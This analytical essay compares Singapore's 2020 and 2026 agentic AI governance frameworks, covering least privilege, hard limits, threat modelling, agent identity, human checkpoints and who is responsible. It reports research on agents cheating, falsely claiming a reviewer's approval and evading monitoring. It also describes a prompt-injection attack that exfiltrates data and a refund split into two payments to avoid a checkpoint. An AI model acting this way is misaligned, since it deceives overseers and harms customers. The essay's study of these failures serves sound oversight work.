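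### Building the limits in

After choosing a suitable task, the deployer is supposed to bound the remaining risk through the agent's design. This step is new since 2020.

IMDA starts with least privilege, the rule that an agent gets only the tools and data its task needs. A coding assistant that already has current software documentation may not need a broad web search tool. Separating agents by function also helps, since an IT helpdesk agent has no reason to open personnel files. The retailer could apply least privilege by letting its agent look up one order at a time, using the order number and the customer's email address, instead of searching the whole customer database.

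For routine processes, IMDA recommends limiting an agent's autonomy by giving it the kind of standard operating procedure that companies write for employees. It cites Grab, a Singapore-based ride-hailing company, which guides its agents this way. Such procedures make an agent more predictable but less flexible. If they fixed every step, an ordinary program could do the job without an agent, but IMDA observes that most business systems already combine fixed rules with some autonomy.

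Containment limits the damage when other safeguards fail. A deployer can run an agent that executes code or does other high-risk work in a closed environment with little access to networks or data, and should have a procedure for taking it offline. Of these measures, shutdown has the clearest precedent in the 2020 framework.

Version 1.5 adds a preference for deterministic limits, which produce the same result every time, over instructions in a prompt. The retailer could write "never refund more than S$100" in the agent's instructions, but the model processes that sentence along with the rest of its input, including anything a dishonest customer has written, and may give the wrong text more weight. If the payment software rejects any request above S$100, the limit holds whatever the model outputs. In its case study on OpenClaw, the open-source assistant, IMDA warns that an agent may bypass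 or "forget" safeguards in a prompt, and that such safeguards tend to vary from user to user.

Hard limits work only where someone can write the rule down. Software can check the amount, the delivery date and the order number, but not whether a kettle arrived cracked. A cap therefore reduces the loss from each false claim but not the number of false claims the agent pays. IMDA accepts that another model may detect harmful content better than a fixed rule, because such content takes many forms. Where a limit is less reliable, IMDA recommends more monitoring or a human review.

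The preference for hard limits is probably the most useful change in this part of the framework. A refund cap works even when no employee is watching, and it works for any model. It mainly inconveniences honest customers with expensive goods, who have to wait for a person to approve their refunds.

### Thinking like an attacker

Threat modelling adds detail about how an attack could happen, which ratings for impact and likelihood mostly leave out. The deployer writes down specific ways someone could compromise the system, each as a sequence of steps, and then checks which safeguards would interrupt the sequence. IMDA names three common threats to agents: memory poisoning (planting false information where the agent will later retrieve it), tool misuse, and privilege compromise (gaining the use of someone else's permissions). It wants deployers to update the threat model regularly, because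 risk assessment is continuous.

Taint tracing is a way to follow untrusted data through a complicated system. The deployer marks the data as tainted where it enters, maps every route it can take, and treats whatever the system derives from it as tainted too. Problems are likely wherever tainted data reaches a tool that can do damage.

In the refund agent, the model reads the customer's message and writes a plan, which supplies the amount to the payment tool. The amount is tainted because the customer's words could have influenced it. The retailer can prevent this by having the payment software take the amount from the order record instead. If the agent saves a note about the conversation, hostile text in the note could also affect the next customer's case days later, when the connection would be harder to notice.

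The framework describes both methods only briefly and refers readers to draft guidance from the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore for the details. A small retailer would probably need outside help to apply the methods.

### Giving an agent an identity

Limits on permissions are of little use if nobody can tell which agent is using them. In the first version of the agentic framework, IMDA recommended that each agent have a unique identity tied to whoever is responsible for it, and that deployers record whether an agent was acting independently or on behalf of a particular person. In version 1.5, IMDA also recommended cryptographic verification and a central system to issue and track all of an organisation's agent identities, so that the organisation can spot anomalies and remove agents it no longer needs.

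Authorisation determines what the identified agent may do. Version 1.5 says that permissions should generally cover a defined scope, expire after a set time or session, and not pass from one agent to another. An agent that needs more permissions should have to request them through an explicit route. Both versions include a rule of thumb that people should not be able to give an agent more permissions than they have themselves. For example, a shop assistant who may refund up to S$50 should not be able to issue a S$200 refund through an agent.

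That rule suits an employee's assistant better than an agent that deals with the public. The customer with the kettle starts the refund but has no authority to issue it, so the agent's permission has to come from someone at the retailer, perhaps the head of customer service. The retailer then has to keep the customer's request separate from the manager's authority, because a prompt injection attack is meant to make the agent mistake one for the other.

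IMDA openly admits that current identity systems have gaps. They typically grant fixed permissions, while an agent may need permissions that change with the task and the level of risk. They also tend to assume a single individual behind each login. IMDA gives two cases that they handle badly:

- An agent may serve several users with different permissions. If a manager who can approve S$500 and an assistant who can approve S$50 share a conversation with the same agent, the system has to work out whose limit applies to each request, and whether the agent may tell the assistant what it learned for the manager.
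- An agent may create sub-agents, which may create more. A refund agent might start one sub-agent to check a courier's records and another to compare photographs of the damage. Neither needs to make payments, but each needs an identity and some permissions, possibly for only a few seconds.

Developers are extending existing standards to cover these cases. One is OAuth, a widely used method for giving one program limited access to another. IMDA presents its recommendations as practices to use until better solutions mature. They would help the retailer much more with one long-lived agent than with a system that constantly creates new ones.

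### The November 2026 debate

All of this advice concerns an organisation's own agents. It gives the retailer no way to check someone else's agent, such as a customer's shopping assistant that requests a refund for her.

Tin Pei Ling, a member of parliament, took up this problem on 4 November 2026 in an adjournment motion, which lets a member raise an issue and hear the government's reply. According to CNA's *Adjournment motion on national digital identity infrastructure for AI agents* (2026), she argued that agents act on people's behalf and can no longer be treated as machines that humans operate, so they need to be identifiable and accountable. AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026) reported that she proposed a registry where different parties could verify an agent's identity and mandate.

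Jasmin Lau, a senior minister of state at MDDI, supported the aims but did not commit the government to a national registry. She said that confidence in agents depends on knowing who an agent is, what it is authorised to do and who is accountable for it. She wanted agents to work across platforms without separate "walled gardens", and described several projects already under way:

- The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the central bank and financial regulator, is developing Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime with financial institutions and AI firms. The system would verify an agent's identity and authority before a transaction goes through, and keep records for auditors.
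- IMDA is working with GoDaddy, Infoblox, Cloudflare and Google to see whether the Domain Name System, which translates website names into network addresses, could also identify agents.
- GovTech, the government's technology agency, is building an internal registry of public agencies' agents and the officers responsible for them.

Lau also mentioned work by private companies, including Visa and Google. The government plans to build on emerging standards and to assess whether shared infrastructure, such as a national registry, may eventually be needed.

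Waiting is reasonable while the standards are unsettled, since an early registry could commit Singapore to a design that other countries do not adopt. But the separate projects could produce some of the walled gardens that Lau wants to avoid, where a bank's system might recognise an agent that a shop's system does not. Even a complete registry, which could show that a shopping assistant belongs to a real customer and has permission to request refunds, would leave the retailer to check whether the refund claim is true.

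### How three companies set their limits

IMDA added case studies from Dayos, MSD and OCBC to this part of version 1.5. The companies describe their own systems, and none of the case studies includes an outside evaluation.

Dayos, a Singapore-based company that sells office automation software, replaced its own IT ticketing system with an agent built on its product. The company scored every type of ticket on three points: how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a human could realistically review each step. It then used the scores to place each type in one of three tiers.

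| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: low severity, fully reversible | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | Resolve the ticket after the user confirms; a reviewer audits a sample biweekly |
| 2: moderate severity, partially reversible | 30% | Corrections to how systems exchange data, failed connections | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
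| 3: high severity, limited reversibility | 10% | Security changes, permission modifications, releases of new software | Nothing |

Dayos says the change took 45 days and saves US$121,000 a year in licence fees. It reports no error rate, so readers cannot tell whether tickets are assigned to the right tiers.

Some of the placements look doubtful. Dayos treats access requests as fully reversible, but if the agent gives the wrong person access to a folder, revoking it later does not undo what that person has already read. Password resets are a well-known way to take over someone's account. In Tier 1, the user who made the request also confirms the agent's proposal, which offers little protection if that user is dishonest. The boundary between access requests, which the agent may handle, and permission modifications, which it may not, is also unclear.

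The three factors Dayos scored are close to the severity, reversibility and feasibility factors PDPC set out in 2020. Dayos did not score the newer likelihood factors, such as exposure to hostile text, which may be why a password reset counts as low risk. The case still demonstrates a clear rule for turning scores into permissions, which neither framework supplies.

MSD, a pharmaceutical company with 75,000 employees, sorts its agents into five levels of agency based on factors including their permissions, data and human oversight. Agents at the lowest levels get a quick review, those in the middle go through an AI impact assessment, and those at higher levels need a review of the technical architecture and, where appropriate, testing. MSD is still building the software that will enforce its policies while agents run, and says it will not enable the higher levels of autonomy until that software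 is in place.

OCBC limits its agents to narrow tasks. At its private banking subsidiary, Bank of Singapore, agents extract information from tax filings and company reports, draft a memo on the source of a client's wealth, and check the draft. They make no decisions about clients, and people review the work partway through and at the end. This is the most cautious of the three designs, though the bank still depends on reviewers to catch errors in a well-written memo.

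### What the factors leave out

The factors on IMDA's list cover the agent's task, surroundings and design, but not how prone the underlying model is to breaking rules. If two retailers gave their agents the same tools and instructions, the agents would get the same rating even if they ran on different models.

Agents built on different models could behave very differently. In December 2026 Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. It includes how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios for each of 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the company counts tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. The cheating rate ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to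 62.8%, almost eighty times as high, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Rates also differed between models from the same supplier, so knowing the supplier does not replace testing the model. Gray Swan measured 8.0% for another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon.

These percentages do not predict how often an agent will misbehave in a shop. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study of 8,600 real coding sessions, found that agents severely misrepresented their success in around 2% of them and severely evaded monitoring in a similar share. Some agents falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. A 2% rate is still considerable for a system that handles thousands of cases, and the problem is not confined to one or two models. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in every one of the institute's capability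 evaluations. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against a user's intention.

IMDA added the system complexity factor because components can interact in unexpected ways. Agents can also pick up bad behaviour, such as cheating, from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on six leading models. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated as well. Rejecting the cheat offered only limited protection, as 34% of agents cheated even after seeing an AI reviewer reject a teammate's attempt. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A retailer that expands from one refund agent to a team therefore needs to know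 how its model behaves both alone and alongside other agents.

IMDA could fairly reply that it calls its list "non-exhaustive", so a deployer can add a row for the model. MDDI said, in answer to a parliamentary question about the framework, that controls should match an AI system's risks and level of autonomy, and "risks" is broad enough to include a model that cheats. Testing before deployment may also reveal the problem. Hard limits hold regardless of the model, so even the model that cheated most in Gray Swan's test could not issue a S$500 refund through software that caps refunds at S$100.

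Hard limits do much less to prevent cheating within an agent's permissions. Faisal describes a Gray Swan scenario in which an agent had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. A refund agent told to clear its queue could likewise produce excellent figures, without ever reaching the payment cap, by closing difficult complaints it hadn't resolved.

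IMDA says that some risk will always remain after safeguards are in place, and that each organisation must decide whether this residual risk is tolerable. A retailer can make that decision properly only if it knows what it is accepting, and nothing in the list prompts it to find out how its model behaves. Adding the missing factor would take one more row in the table. A harder problem to fix is that the retailer accepts the residual risk on behalf of its customers, who bear some of it but have no say in the decision.

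## Human oversight: from the loop to the checkpoint

Limits on tools and permissions do not remove all risk, and both frameworks rely partly on people to catch what remains. The 2020 framework covers how closely a person should be involved in a decision, while the agentic framework covers the points in an agent's work at which a person should step in.

### In, over and out of the loop

PDPC described three arrangements in the 2020 framework:

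- Human-in-the-loop means that the AI only recommends, and nothing happens until a person approves. A doctor may use AI to identify possible diagnoses of an unfamiliar condition, but she makes the final choice. The system has to give her enough information to choose well, such as the factors it used and their weights.
- Human-over-the-loop means that a person supervises and can take over if something unexpected happens. PDPC's example is a GPS navigator that offers several routes and lets the driver change the settings during the trip, for instance because of congestion.
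- Human-out-of-the-loop means that the system acts with no option of human override. Examples are automatic product recommendations and the airline scheduling program described earlier.

PDPC changed its definition of "over the loop" between editions. In the 2019 edition, it said only that people could adjust parameters while the algorithm ran. The second edition added that people supervise the model and can take over when it fails. PDPC kept the GPS example, which fits the older definition better because a driver who picks a route is not really watching for the navigator to fail.

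A company can use more than one arrangement. Suade Labs, which sells regulatory reporting software to financial institutions, keeps a person in the loop because interpreting the results takes expert knowledge and mistakes are costly. It uses human-over-the-loop for tuning the model, because some clients prefer false alarms to missed cases and others prefer the reverse. Grab keeps people out of the loop when it matches drivers with passengers, because it makes over 5,000 matches a minute and a poor match does little harm. If each match took ten seconds to review, Grab would need more than 800 reviewers working at once.

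### Why an agent's work does not fit one loop

Each of these arrangements describes a person's role in one decision, or in many decisions of the same kind. But the retailer's refund agent takes several different kinds of step in a row, from looking up an order to paying out. If an employee has to approve every step, she might as well process the refund herself. If she only supervises, the agent may have paid out before she opens the case. Taking her out of the loop would remove oversight of a S$900 refund as well as a S$20 one.

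PDPC's definition of human-in-the-loop also assumes that the AI only gives advice. An agent has usually acted several times before it asks for approval, and those earlier actions can change what the approval means. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file called report.csv, and it then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine, so a person who sees only this request has no reason to refuse it.

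### Four levels and four kinds of checkpoint

The agentic framework's four levels of human involvement largely recombine the older arrangements, as the refund agent shows.

| Level in the agentic framework | When the refund agent needs approval | Nearest arrangement from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Before every action | In the loop throughout |
| Agent and human collaborate | Before significant steps, such as any payment; an employee can also pause the agent or take over | In the loop at those steps, over the loop between them |
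| Agent operates, human approves | Only at critical steps or failures, such as a payment above S$100 | In the loop at those steps, mostly out of it elsewhere |
| Agent operates, human observes | Never, though someone may audit its work later | Out of the loop |

At the two middle levels, a person's role changes during a single task, which the 2020 framework did not describe. To decide where approval is necessary, IMDA suggests four kinds of checkpoint:

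- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in healthcare or law;
- irreversible actions, such as deleting data permanently, sending messages or making payments;
- atypical behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median;
- actions that the user has chosen to control, such as purchases above a certain amount.

Read literally, the second item would require approval for every refund and every confirmation email. IMDA probably does not intend this, since its third level requires approval only for payments above a set amount, but the retailer has to choose that amount without much guidance. The third item depends on software to recognise unusual behaviour, so a person may never see cases the software misses.

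IMDA included all four kinds of checkpoint in version 1.0 and advised keeping approval requests short and clear instead of showing long logs. It also suggested that people edit an agent's plan when a simple yes or no would be too crude. However, version 1.0 had only one line on checking the approvers, which recommended regular audits of how effective human oversight was.

Version 1.5 gives much more guidance on approvers. IMDA recommends measuring how often they reject or modify an agent's actions (the override rate) and how long they take to respond. It also recommends looking for approvers whose decisions differ sharply from the norm. Approvers should have the expertise to judge the work, and may have to justify high-risk decisions in writing. Approval requests should make the risk clear, perhaps with a confidence score. Both versions add automated monitoring, which can alert a person to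 anomalies between checkpoints.

Another addition is refusal by default. The system should deny an action if it cannot reach a supervisor, or if the action is of a new kind that no approval policy covers. A customer who claims S$900 for a refrigerator at two in the morning would then have to wait until the shop opens. This default is sensible for payments, but less so for an agent whose job is to stop something harmful, because denying its action could be more dangerous than allowing it.

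### The argument for checkpoints

IMDA states that humans must remain accountable for what agents do and that continuous oversight of every agent workflow is impractical at scale. It concludes that people should oversee agents at selected points.

The first premise is hard to dispute when applied to organisations, since a retailer should not be able to blame its software for a wrongful refusal. But IMDA says that the humans who oversee agents remain accountable too, which is harder to accept when the employee who clicks "approve" may have had no realistic chance of spotting the error. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026), a study of people supervising a coding agent, argues that a final approval step is not enough for meaningful responsibility, because people can be formally responsible without the understanding they need to exercise that responsibility.

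Arithmetic supports the second premise. Suppose the retailer receives 2,000 claims a day, each claim takes four steps, and an employee needs half a minute to approve a step. Approving everything would take about 67 hours a day, which is more than eight full-time employees could do. If only the 100 largest refunds needed approval, one person could approve them in 50 minutes. But the premise depends on scale, which the deployer chooses. Bank of Singapore can have people review every source-of-wealth memo because a private bank produces relatively few of them and each is worth an expert's time.

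Even if both premises are true, the conclusion needs a third, that a person at a checkpoint can tell whether to approve. Otherwise, checkpoints would make oversight feasible but not effective. IMDA recognises this danger and warns about automation bias, the tendency to over-trust an automated system, especially one that has been reliable so far, and about alert fatigue. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) uses the term "approval fatigue" for the point at which users stop paying close attention to what they approve.

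### How often people catch an agent's mistakes

The largest recent test comes from Anthropic, which has a product to promote. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers using Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% when the command appeared early in a session to about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests, which is consistent with approval fatigue.

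An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, and Anthropic has made it the default for most subscribers in place of human approval. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary developers. But even if they had caught three times as many of the dangerous commands, they would have missed more than half.

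Dissanayake and colleagues gave people more time and a more demanding job. Thirty-six participants each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code had a defect that the supplied checks did not catch. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants fixed 28 of these 71 defects. For 34 of the 43 defects they did not fix, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five.

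Participants did some checking beyond the supplied tests in 65 of the 71 cases, so laziness does not explain most of these failures. But a targeted check produced evidence that could have exposed the defect in only 35 cases. Many participants just reran an existing example or asked the agent to check its own code.

The same experiment suggests how quickly trust returns. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task where the agent had visibly failed, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain, but it fits the idea that a success makes people less careful.

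Older research on AI advice is more encouraging about experts. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The evidence for bias was much weaker where domain experts did realistic tasks, and many of the studies that found bias used online workers with no stake in the result. This supports IMDA's advice to choose approvers with relevant expertise. So do the results for hidden defects, where beginners fixed 17% and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though both groups were small.

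Dissanayake and colleagues, however, found no link between experience with agentic tools and success in fixing defects. Regular users may even check less over time. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that people give it more autonomy as they gain experience.

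### Short requests and missing history

Hossain and colleagues tested what an approval request should contain. They divided 80 volunteers among four versions of a request and had each person make 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe actions.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
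| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The short description did worst, even though IMDA advises keeping requests short and avoiding long logs. A retailer that asked its staff only "Refund S$900 to this customer?" would technically follow that advice. But IMDA also wants requests to give context, so the last version in the table is probably closest to what it intends. That version's advantage over the log is uncertain. After adjustment, it had an estimated 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals, with a 95% interval from 19.7 fewer to 3.8 more. The reviewers may also have been unusually alert, because half of the requests were unsafe, a far higher share than most employees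 would see.

A better request does not make up for missing history. When a violation depended on a connection across several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions both with the log and with the organised summary.

Reading an agent's record afterwards is difficult too. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, on an agent that uses a web browser. In one food order, a participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items added to the cart, but the cart contained only two. A redesigned display showing the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right.

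It is therefore hard to supervise an agent through only a few checkpoints. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that supervisors need a working mental model of a large and varied stream of activity, and that sparse checkpoints give them little material for one. Suppose the refund agent needs approval for refunds above S$100 and pays a S$180 claim as two refunds of S$90. Neither payment reaches the checkpoint. The employee who approves large refunds sees only reasonable requests and may conclude that the agent is working well.

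Adding checkpoints would give the reviewer more information but make it harder to stay attentive. None of these experiments compared frequent and sparse checkpoints on the same work, so they don't show how many checkpoints are best. Some evidence supports asking bigger questions less often. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users reject 3% of requests to run individual commands but 39% of the plans it proposes. Users may read the plans more carefully, or the plans may contain more that they want to change.

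*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists plan review among the alternatives to simple confirmation, along with flagging irreversible actions and letting people redirect an agent mid-task. Plan review would not have protected the user in the invoice example, because the agent read the hostile note after it had started work. A deployer would still need a later checkpoint, and a request that shows where the file came from.

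The weak part of IMDA's argument is its unstated third premise, that people can judge the requests they are asked to approve. Checkpoints are clearly better than requiring approval for everything, but deployers should measure how well people judge those requests.

### Override rate and response time

Version 1.5's two indicators are an attempt at such measurement. IMDA says a low override rate may signal rubber-stamping and a short response time may signal automation bias or fatigue. But the same override rate can come from very different situations.

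Suppose the retailer's employees review 10,000 proposed refunds and reject 100, an override rate of 1%. If they never reject a correct refund, the override rate is the agent's error rate multiplied by the share of errors they catch.

| | Careful reviewers, good agent | Careless reviewers, poor agent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's error rate | 1% | 10% |
| Wrong refunds proposed | 100 | 1,000 |
| Share of errors caught | 100% | 10% |
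| Refunds rejected | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong refunds paid | 0 | 900 |

The two columns would look identical on the retailer's dashboard. Anthropic's approval figures are similarly hard to interpret. Users approved 97% of commands, which suggested to the company that they were clicking reflexively, but most of the commands were probably safe. Only the experiment with dangerous commands showed how much people were missing.

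The retailer could run a similar test by planting, say, 200 false claims in the queue, with the payment tool disconnected for those cases. Careful reviewers would reject nearly all of them. If the reviewers rejected only 20, or 10%, the retailer could estimate the agent's true error rate by dividing the 1% override rate by that 10%, which gives 10%. With only 200 planted claims, the plausible range would be roughly 7% to 17%, which is wide but still rules out an error rate of 1%. The planted claims have to be about as hard to spot as real ones, because easier ones would make the reviewers look better than they are.

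A second method is to have an experienced employee recheck a random sample of approved refunds. In a sample of 300, she should find no errors in the first situation and about 27 in the second. This works only if a closer look can show whether a refund was justified, and even an expert may be unable to tell whether a kettle arrived cracked. IMDA recommends auditing whether oversight is effective, which could include either method, but it names neither.

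Response time is also ambiguous. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes where they did not, which fits IMDA's suggestion. But participants probably spent some of the extra time repairing the defect, so the difference does not show that slower reviewers notice more. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people with the organised summary were faster than those with the log and, if anything, approved fewer unsafe actions. Response times are therefore worth comparing only for similar requests in the same format. If the retailer set a minimum response time, employees could meet it by waiting before they clicked.

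Searching for outlying reviewers has a similar flaw. If nine out of ten employees approve every claim without reading it, the search will flag the one who does read them.

### Checkpoints at Tencent and X0PA

IMDA's case studies show how two companies chose their checkpoints. Tencent, the Chinese technology company, makes CodeBuddy, a coding agent that its own engineers use. By default, approval depends on the type of action:

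| Action | Approval |
|---|---|
| Reading files and directory listings | Not needed |
| Editing files | Needed, and valid for one session |
| Running shell commands, which give direct instructions to the computer | Needed, and then permanent for that project or command |
| Making network requests | Needed |
| Using external tools | Set by rules to allow, ask or deny, with a trust check when a new tool server connects |

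Users and organisations can loosen these settings for a prototype or tighten them for a project with access to live systems. CodeBuddy also explains complicated commands in plain language. Before a database backup, for example, users see where the copy will go and that the original will not change. If a command looks suspicious, the system can request new approval even if the user has already allowed similar commands.

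The defaults mostly follow IMDA's advice, but permanent approval for shell commands is surprising, because shell commands can also edit files, and approval for an ordinary edit expires with the session. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a permanent approval rule for shell commands, according to Anthropic, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. CodeBuddy's check for suspicious commands is meant to limit this danger, but Tencent doesn't report how many it catches.

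The plain-language explanations help only if they are accurate. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes Google DeepMind's work anticipating attacks that use harmless-looking summaries to win a reviewer's approval. Hossain and colleagues build their summaries from a separate record of the agent's actions, not from the agent's own account.

X0PA, which sells recruitment software, keeps people involved at two main checkpoints, shortlisting and final selection. Its agents give each candidate a matching score and a rationale for the ranking. Recruiters can override the recommendations, and X0PA can use their feedback to refine the system. The company trains recruiters to watch for cases the agents handle badly, such as unusual career paths, candidates with little recorded history, and interviews where the agent misses context.

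These specific warnings are more useful than a general reminder to be careful. But a recruiter who sees the score first may find it hard to form an independent view. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes this as anchoring, in which people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before making their own. X0PA does not report an override rate or a test with planted errors, so it is unclear how often recruiters disagree with the ranking when they should.

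The position of the first checkpoint also matters. If 300 people apply and a recruiter reads only the 20 applications with the highest scores, she can reject a poor candidate whom the agent ranked too high, but she will miss a good one with an unusual career whom it ranked 180th. Her override rate will not include that mistake. To find it, she would have to read some of the applications the agent ranked lower.

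## Who is responsible: deployers, suppliers and users

An employee who approves a false refund claim has failed at a task her employer gave her. That doesn't settle who has to explain the payment, or who bears the loss. People use the word "responsible" for all three, and so do Singapore's frameworks, so it helps to separate them:

- Someone is assigned a task, such as testing the refund agent before launch.
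- Someone has to give an account, which means explaining what the agent did and why the organisation allowed it.
- Someone is liable in law, which means that a court can order them to pay compensation or a regulator can penalise them.

Responsibilities for an AI agent can fall on different people. A developer may test a refund agent, while the head of customer service has to explain a bad refund and the company pays for it.

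IMDA uses "accountable" in more than one sense. In the agentic framework, the organisations that deploy agents and the people who oversee the agents are accountable, and human accountability "also extends" to end users. A retailer might discipline an employee who approves refunds without reading them, but a customer who lost money would normally claim against the retailer. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from the same month as version 1.5, instead treats accountability as a reason for making someone liable, because they took on an obligation or were at fault.

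In 2020, PDPC left liability out of its framework and warned that adopting the framework would not exempt an organisation from existing law. The agentic framework also deals almost entirely with tasks and accounts rather than liability, but its wording makes this less clear.

### From three actors to six

The 2020 framework describes three groups: solution providers who develop AI, organisations that deploy it, and individuals who buy or use the result. An organisation that builds its own system is its own solution provider.

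In 2024 the AI Verify Foundation proposed dividing responsibility among model developers, cloud companies, "application deployers" and end users according to how much each one controls, as cloud computing companies already do with their customers. A cloud company secures the infrastructure, its customers look after the applications they run on it, and a published list sets out which safeguards each side has to provide.

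For AI, the division of responsibility would depend on the type of model. A retailer that downloads a model and runs it on its own computers has more control than a retailer that sends requests to a closed model, so it would take on more tasks, such as getting the model from a reputable platform in case someone has tampered with the copy. The foundation wanted model developers to lead the work on this division because they know their models best, and it admitted that the details would take time.

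Since no list of tasks covers every accident, the foundation also proposed safety nets for liability. One was indemnity, a promise to cover someone else's loss. Adobe, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had already begun to cover some risks for their customers, such as copyright claims, though a copyright indemnity would not help the retailer with a false refund. Another was no-fault insurance, which pays regardless of who caused the harm, as some American motor policies do. The agentic framework includes none of the safety nets.

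Version 1.5 has six roles. The table applies them to the refund agent, which the retailer built itself using other companies' products.

| Role in version 1.5 | Who plays it for the refund agent | Nearest actor in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The company that trained the language model | Solution provider |
| Platform provider | The company whose software the retailer used to build the agent | Solution provider |
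| Tooling provider | The payment company whose service the agent calls | Solution provider |
| System provider, or app developer | The retailer's own developers | Solution provider |
| Deployer | The retailer | Organisation |
| End user | The customer who writes in | Individual |

Version 1.0 did not separate platform providers from system providers. The split is useful because the two can fail in different ways. The platform company has failed if its platform does not enforce a refund cap that the retailer set, but the platform may have worked correctly if the retailer never set one.

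A longer chain also makes it harder to match responsibility to control, because each actor may control too little of the system. The model developer can train its model to resist hostile messages but doesn't know that a retailer will let it issue refunds, and the retailer, which does know, can't retrain the model. The working group of more than 20 lawyers, officials, academics and industry representatives behind IMDA's discussion paper disagreed about how to divide responsibility. Some members expected developers to guard only against general risks, such as hallucination, and deployers to handle the risks of a particular use. Others replied that developers have the most control over their models and should provide strong safeguards and more information to everyone further down the chain. Both views have merit for the refund agent, since only the retailer can sensibly choose a refund cap,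 but it depends on the developer to retrain a closed model.

### Inside the deployer's organisation

IMDA illustrates how a deployer could divide the tasks among four groups:

- Leaders set the goals, the permitted uses, the limits on data and the procedure for escalating problems.
- Product teams design, build, test and monitor the agent, and teach people to use it.
- Security teams set the minimum safeguards, study possible threats and regularly attack the system to find its weaknesses.
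- Users follow the policies, attend training and report faults promptly.

PDPC gave similar advice in 2020, but also suggested a coordinating body with members from across the organisation and a proper handover whenever key staff change, neither of which is in the new list. The handover matters at least as much for agents, since a refund agent may still be running on permissions set by someone who left two years ago.

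A bad refund could go through without anyone being held responsible, because each of the four groups can say that it did its part. The leaders permitted refunds, the product team tested the agent, the security team approved the safeguards, and an employee clicked "approve".

PwC Singapore, a professional services firm, avoids this problem by naming an owner. It built a system of three agents that drafts the research and analysis sections of internal reports. In IMDA's case study, PwC describes four roles. The "use case owner" confirms that the system serves a legitimate business need, and remains accountable for its responsible use and for ensuring suitable human oversight. A technology risk team advises on risks and controls. The AI Factory, PwC's development unit, builds and monitors the system and manages model updates so that users don't have to. Subject specialists check and approve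 the text before anyone relies on it.

PwC's division of responsibility is better than the general illustration because one person or office must answer for the whole system, and people other than its builders also judge its risks. But PwC's is an easy case, since the agents only write drafts for experts to read. At the retailer, the natural owner would be the head of customer service. She would need the power to switch off the payment tool, or she would be answering for something she could not change. IMDA does not ask deployers to name such an owner, and its advice on agent identity allows a whole department to be accountable.

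### Suppliers that are hard to see into

IMDA tells deployers to make clear in their contracts with outside parties who has which obligations, especially on security, performance and data protection. If gaps remain, the deployer should reconsider whether it can tolerate the risk.

Contracts help less when the deployer cannot tell what a supplier's agent is doing, such as what information it relies on, what it infers from conversations or where the data goes. IMDA advises deployers to demand disclosures and technical features such as access keys that work only for certain functions, a separate identity token for each agent and logs of every tool call. If the supplier cannot provide them, the deployer can look for an alternative, build its own agent or narrow the use case, for example by keeping the agent away from sensitive data.

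In 2020 PDPC also told organisations to get information from suppliers, but that information covered the training data, the variables and their weights, and the safeguards against bias. Those details help to explain a model's decision, such as refusing someone a loan. A retailer whose agent both pays out money and refuses claims would also need a log of tool calls, which helps to reconstruct how the agent came to pay S$900 to a stranger.

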